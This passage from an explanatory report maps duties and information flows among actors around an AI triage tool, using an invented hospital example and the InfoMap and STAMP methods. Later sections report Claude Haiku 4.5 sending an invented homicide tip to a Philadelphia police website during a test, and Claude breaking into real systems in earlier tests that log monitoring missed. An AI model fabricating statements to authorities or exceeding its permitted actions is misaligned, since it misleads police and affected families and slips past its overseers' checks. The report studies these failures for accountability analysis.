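Injured patients can also claim under product liability law, which requires them to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a tool the hospital bought in 2025 would remain under the older rules, which were less clear about software. The European Commission also proposed a separate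 AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

Porter and colleagues cite a healthcare study that advised hospitals to use only AI tools that present information, not ones that recommend treatment, until lawmakers revise product liability. Until then, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may bear all of the liability. The hospital's tool recommends treatment, so the hospital should agree with its supplier in advance on who pays if a recommendation is wrong.

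### Who should act and who gets hurt

Duties can also come from sources other than the law. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who ought to deal with 24 risks from AI. The survey, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's reasoning and could change their answers. They rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, once for responsibility and once for vulnerability.

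Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey treated as a single group. Users and members of the public affected by AI had vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, but the affected public's responsibility ratings were 2 to 3. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable, typically with a rating of 2.

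This kind of mismatch isn't a fault in itself. Saeri and colleagues compare it to aviation, where passengers are the most exposed but engineers and regulators are responsible for prevention. In aviation, compulsory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people responsible, but Saeri and colleagues think the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

The ratings are less useful for assigning particular duties. The survey defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, which an analyst using the York notation would record separately. A regulator might score 5 because it ought to act, even if it has no staff to do it. The hospital could still borrow the idea of rating exposure, and mark on its map that patients are the most exposed to harm from a bad suggestion and can do little about it.

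### Three faults to look for

The gaps are easier to find once the analyst has put the duties, owners and powers side by side. Part of the hospital's record might look like this. The entries, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Duty | Owner | Who can demand an explanation | What the owner can do | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on the hospital's own kinds of patient | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No owner |
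| Check each suggestion before anyone acts on it | Doctor and triage nurse | Head of the emergency department | Overrule the tool | Two owners |
| Make sure a new version of the model is safe before use | Hospital IT department | Executive board | Install updates, but not test or delay the model | Too little power |
| Report wrong suggestions to the tool maker | Quality and safety office | Health-care inspectorate | Collect cases and send them | None |

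A duty that nobody owns is easy to miss because nobody complains about it. Ryan and colleagues found such a duty in a tool under development that predicts complications of diabetes. The developer trained it on patient records in which people from less deprived areas outnumbered those from more deprived areas by about 20 to 1. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the other. Clinic staff had kept the records to treat patients, and nobody was responsible for collecting data to train an AI system. The York team added a new duty to compensate for the bias and gave it to the AI developer, which had the skills to do it. The developer can't remove the bias completely, but it now has to explain what it did and what risk remains.

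Giving a duty several owners may add safety if each owner makes a separate check and knows that the others' checks don't replace it. But if the doctor and the nurse simply share the duty to check the tool, each may assume that the other has done it. The hospital could instead have the nurse check that the tool has read the right patient's notes, and have the doctor judge the suggestion itself. *What's my role?*, an earlier York draft by Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), includes duplicated duties among the problems that a responsibility diagram can expose, along with conflicting and unassigned ones.

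The hardest fault to repair is a duty whose owner lacks the power to fulfil it. For example, the Dutch supervisor of algorithms had to coordinate oversight without formal powers, and a driver is supposed to take over from an automated car instantly. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that an actor needs both knowledge and control to be properly responsible, and that AI supply chains tend to separate the two. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and customers may never hear about the failures. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, but also give suppliers duties that match what they know and can prevent.

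The hospital's IT department can't test or delay a change that the cloud company makes to the model. The hospital could negotiate a contract that gives the department advance notice and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. If the suppliers refuse, the duty should move to the tool maker, which chose the model and can decide whether to keep using it.

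## Tracing information between the actors

According to the hospital's record of duties, the quality and safety office reports wrong suggestions to the tool maker. No fault appears in the record, but if the tool maker never passes the reports on, the model developer can't correct errors it doesn't know about. An actor can fairly be held accountable only for what it could have known and changed, and it could have known anything it would have learned by asking. To find out who could have known what, the analyst adds the flows of information to the ActorMap, which turns it into an InfoMap.

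### Making an InfoMap

Rasmussen and Svedung drew an InfoMap of the dangerous-goods warehouse they studied. It follows a customer's order as it becomes order sheets for whole pallets and for single items, and then the waybill and goods documents that leave with the truck. All of this information stays at the operators' level, which they attribute to the system being stable over time. A map of everyday messages can therefore miss rarer ones that safety depends on, such as a change of objectives sent down to the operators or a report of trouble sent up from them, so the analyst has to ask about those separately.

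At the hospital, the analyst could ask each actor what information it receives about the tool, from whom and in what form, and what it passes on. It helps to ask both the sender and the receiver, since a sender may describe a monthly report that the receiver has never opened. Asking for the most recent example works better than asking what the procedure is.

Objectives change as they pass down the levels, because each level interprets them. The hospital's board may ask for safe triage. The IT department may take this to mean keeping the tool running, while the doctors take it to mean overruling the tool when in doubt. Rasmussen and Svedung want the analyst to check whether the people who set an objective allowed for this reinterpretation.

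Reports going up also need to match the objective because, as Rasmussen and Svedung put it, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the tool maker reports only the share of all suggestions that were right, the hospital can't tell whether the tool is missing urgent cases, which may be a small part of the total.

Some important messages are never written down. In the Vinca Gordon case, an accident involving a road and rail bridge in Sweden, the order for an earlier repair was only verbal and came with no technical specification. A lock bolt deformed during hardening, and the repairers changed the tolerance and lengthened a cylinder without analysing the consequences. Nobody told the inspector, who checked the bridge periodically but not after repairs. An InfoMap based on official documents would have shown the regular inspections but missed the verbal order.

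### The connectivity matrix

The arrows on an InfoMap become hard to read when there are more than a few actors. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore also put the links from their interviews into a "connectivity matrix", a table with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. The analyst then reorders the rows and columns until the marks form blocks along the diagonal. Each block represents a group of people who work closely together, whether or not the organisation chart puts them in the same group.

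Their example has eleven actors, A to K. Actors B, C, D and E form one group, and E, F, G, H and I form another, so E is the only member of both. J acts as a kind of secretary, receiving messages from the second group and passing reports to K and B. If E left, the second group's news could still reach B through J, but the first group would have no way to reply. An investigator would want to talk to E early, even if E has a junior job title.

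The same table can show which links are missing. Six actors have 30 possible one-way links, since each can inform five others. The hospital's full map of 31 actors would have 930, so it makes sense to map the links for one duty or critical event at a time. This invented matrix covers information about wrong suggestions and new versions of the model.

| Sender (down) and receiver (across) | Doctors | Quality office | IT department | Tool maker | Model developer | Inspectorate |
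|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quality office | Yes | | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| IT department | Yes | No | | Yes | No | No |
| Tool maker | No | No | Yes | | No | No |
| Model developer | No | No | No | Yes | | No |
| Inspectorate | No | Yes | No | No | No | |

Ten of the 30 possible links exist. Most of the gaps are harmless. Doctors, for example, have no need to write to the model developer. But the developer's column is empty, so nobody tells the developer about errors. The quality office sends cases to the tool maker and gets no answer, so it can't know whether anyone fixed the problem.

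The gap between the IT department and the quality office is easier to overlook because both are in the same building. The tool maker tells IT when a new version is coming, but IT doesn't tell the quality office. If wrong suggestions doubled the week after an update, the office would see the increase without knowing that the tool had changed. Copying the office on the tool maker's email to IT would fix this.

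The inspectorate gets its information only from the quality office, which is part of the hospital it inspects. That may be enough, but the inspectorate should know that it relies on a single source.

### Influence as well as information

A report can arrive on time and still be wrong because the receiver put pressure on the sender. Rasmussen and Svedung's map of conflicts in shipping shows this kind of pressure. It draws on a Shell study of oil tanker standards and two accounts of the sinking of the ferry Estonia in 1994. The map marks twelve faults among legislators, national administrations, underwriters, classification societies, shipowners, designers, shipyards and captains.

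Many of the faults concern information. Classification societies, which check that ships meet technical standards, communicate poorly with designers. Designers give shipyards inadequate specifications, and captains get inadequate guidance. Other faults come from technology changing faster than laws and established practice.

Two of the twelve faults are that shipowners influence the classification societies and that the industry influences legislators. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition also neutralised the underwriters and national administrations that might have pushed back. Another fault follows from these: owners and classification societies cooperate and don't keep legislators properly informed. On an InfoMap, the link from a society to an owner would look healthy, because certificates arrive as they should. The map would need a second kind of arrow, showing influence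 from the owner back to the society, to warn the reader that the certificates may be too generous.

The map describes each fault in only a short phrase, such as "questionable" for the shipyards' quality assurance, so it works better as a list of things to investigate than as proof. For example, if the tool maker pays the body that certifies its tool, the map should show the payment, and the hospital's analyst should ask whether the body has ever refused a certificate.

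### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had tasked the model with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's report, that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

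The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached homicide investigators. ABC News gives the dates when Anthropic and the police found out in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

| Actor | Part in the event | When it learned of the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Built the model and ran the test | 28 September |
| Philadelphia police | Run the website | 7 October |
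| White House | Received a briefing from Anthropic | By 9 October |
| Press and public | Could question Anthropic and the police | 9 October |
| Victim's family | Could have been hurt by a false lead | Unknown, as the police haven't named the case |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay lasted 81 days. Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days and did not tell the police for another nine.

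Different missing links explain the two periods. During the first, the test's logs contained the tip, but nobody at Anthropic who would have seen the problem received a message about it, so Anthropic didn't yet know that it should alert the police. The police also had a copy, but the spam label that protected the detectives kept them from seeing it. Even a detective who had read the tip would probably have looked for a witness, since nothing in the published wording pointed to an AI company, so the police had no way to alert Anthropic.

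Anthropic knew about the false homicide tip by 28 September but did not notify the Philadelphia police until 7 October, two days before it published its report. It also told the police then that it planned to release a report that Friday, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The police hadn't bought, installed or used the model, so they would be missing from a map that followed the supply chain from Anthropic to its customers, and from a list of the AI Act's providers and deployers. Because the test picked webpages at random, an analyst couldn't have listed the affected sites by name beforehand. But the analyst could have added a box for "owners of websites the model can reach" and asked how Anthropic would notice that it had affected one of them, and whom it would then call.

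### What the public record can answer

Five of Rasmussen and Svedung's eight questions concern what decision-makers know, can do and care about. The record contains answers to some of them for Anthropic.

Anthropic had conveyed its objectives to the model through instructions that forbade it to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything "destructive". ABC News reported that the company acknowledged these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them presumably didn't want the model to send false statements to the police, but only the word "destructive" conveyed this, and it left a lot to interpretation. The public accounts don't identify who wrote the instructions or show whether anyone reviewed them.

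Part of the difficulty was the large amount of status information. An earlier Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes the company's search of its logs for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe.

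Those searches were for break-ins, so a polite message on a web form could easily have gone unnoticed. They were also run only after the tests had finished. According to Bot Mutiny, by the time Anthropic published its October report, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This suggests that Anthropic didn't think its measuring channel was good enough.

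Anthropic could have prevented the tip by banning form submissions or keeping the test off the live internet. It later took all its internal evaluations off the live internet. The public can't tell whether the people running the test understood that a random page might belong to the police. The police had much less control, since they could filter incoming tips but couldn't stop a company's model from sending them.

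Awareness is harder to judge from outside. Nobody at Anthropic chose the police website, so nobody had an obvious moment to consider who would be affected. A risk assessment before the test might have provided that moment, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone did one.

The evidence on priorities is mixed. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the cases it had found as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than the earlier break-ins. But it also published them, notified every government agency involved and, as Fortune reported, began changing its training. What happened during the nine days before it told the police isn't public. Staff may have been checking the facts or looking for similar cases, or Anthropic may have delayed the call until the report was ready. An investigator with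 access to the company could settle this with a few emails.

### Incident reports as an upward flow

Incident reports are part of the upward flow of information in Rasmussen's hierarchy, but there is little agreement on what they should cover for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said after one of its own incidents that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework. Without a standard, the company that caused an incident largely decides whether to report it, to whom and how soon.

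Upward reports can go to others besides a regulator. Rasmussen and Svedung write that when American regulators moved from detailed rules to general duties, they typically required companies to document how they were meeting those duties. Companies had to disclose this to the agency, local officials and the people at risk, who could then apply pressure through the courts, the community or the market. However, fear of lawsuits distorted how companies spent money on risk management.

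The Philadelphia police are both local officials and an affected party. Once they knew about the tip, they could publicly judge Anthropic's conduct and ask for an explanation. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met with company representatives.

A rule that companies must notify affected outsiders within, say, three days of discovering an incident would have shortened the delay by only six days. Only better monitoring could have reduced the 72 days before the discovery. A reporting rule alone might even discourage companies from looking for incidents, since the deadline starts only when they find one.

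### When to use STAMP instead

An InfoMap records existing links, and the analyst has to decide which links should exist. STAMP (Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) helps more with that decision. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it from the same idea of safety as a control problem. Its central diagram, the control structure, also arranges actors by level, but each link needs two paths. Control goes down, for example as a law or an instruction, and feedback goes up to show whether the control is working.

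The simplest version of this check compares each "Yes" in the hospital's matrix with the cell for the reverse direction. Eight of the ten links form four two-way pairs. The other two run one way, from the quality office to the tool maker and from the model developer to the tool maker, and both are among the problems already noted. The check misses the gap between IT and the quality office because both cells are empty. To find that gap, the analyst needs some idea of what a good system would contain.

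*Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023) examined whether Australia's system for controlling road risks was ready for new technology. The researchers drafted a control structure in three two-hour workshops, building on an earlier model of one state. They then showed it to ten outside experts from government, universities and industry in an online workshop. The experts went through it level by level, considering highly automated vehicles and cameras that use AI to spot drivers on their phones.

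The final model has one side for design and construction and another for operations, with 13 international actors above both. These include foreign car makers, because Australia has no car makers of its own, and their design decisions count as a control imposed from abroad. An analyst could treat the hospital's foreign model developer the same way.

Three of the researchers then looked for gaps. They reviewed the experts' comments, since the experts had often raised gaps without being asked. They compared the model with published control structures for civil aviation, rail, construction and a military missile simulation, and asked whether any control or feedback found there was missing from road transport for no good reason. Lastly, they added gaps from their own knowledge. They found missing controls, including in legislation, and missing feedback, such as monitoring for behavioural adaptation,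 in which people change how they drive because of the new technology.

The comparison with other industries is the part most worth copying. It can reveal a link that nobody in the system has thought of, which interviews about existing links are unlikely to do. It works only if the other industry is better at safety and has similar problems, and the researchers had to judge both themselves. The study didn't test whether closing the gaps would prevent harm.

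STAMP takes more work than an InfoMap because the analyst has to specify every control and every piece of feedback. The extra work is worthwhile when a mistake could hurt many people, when the technology is too new to have a history of accidents to learn from, and when someone has the authority to add missing controls or feedback. The hospital could start with the matrix, which might take a few days of interviews, and build a control structure only for updates to the model, since one bad update could affect every patient in the emergency department.

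In the Philadelphia case, a control structure would have helped with the first 72 days. The instruction to the model was a control, so the analyst would have had to say what feedback would show that it was working, and how quickly. A control structure might not have helped with the police, because neither they nor Anthropic controlled the other. An analyst who starts from control relationships could leave the police out, so it is safer to list everyone the system could affect before drawing any arrows.
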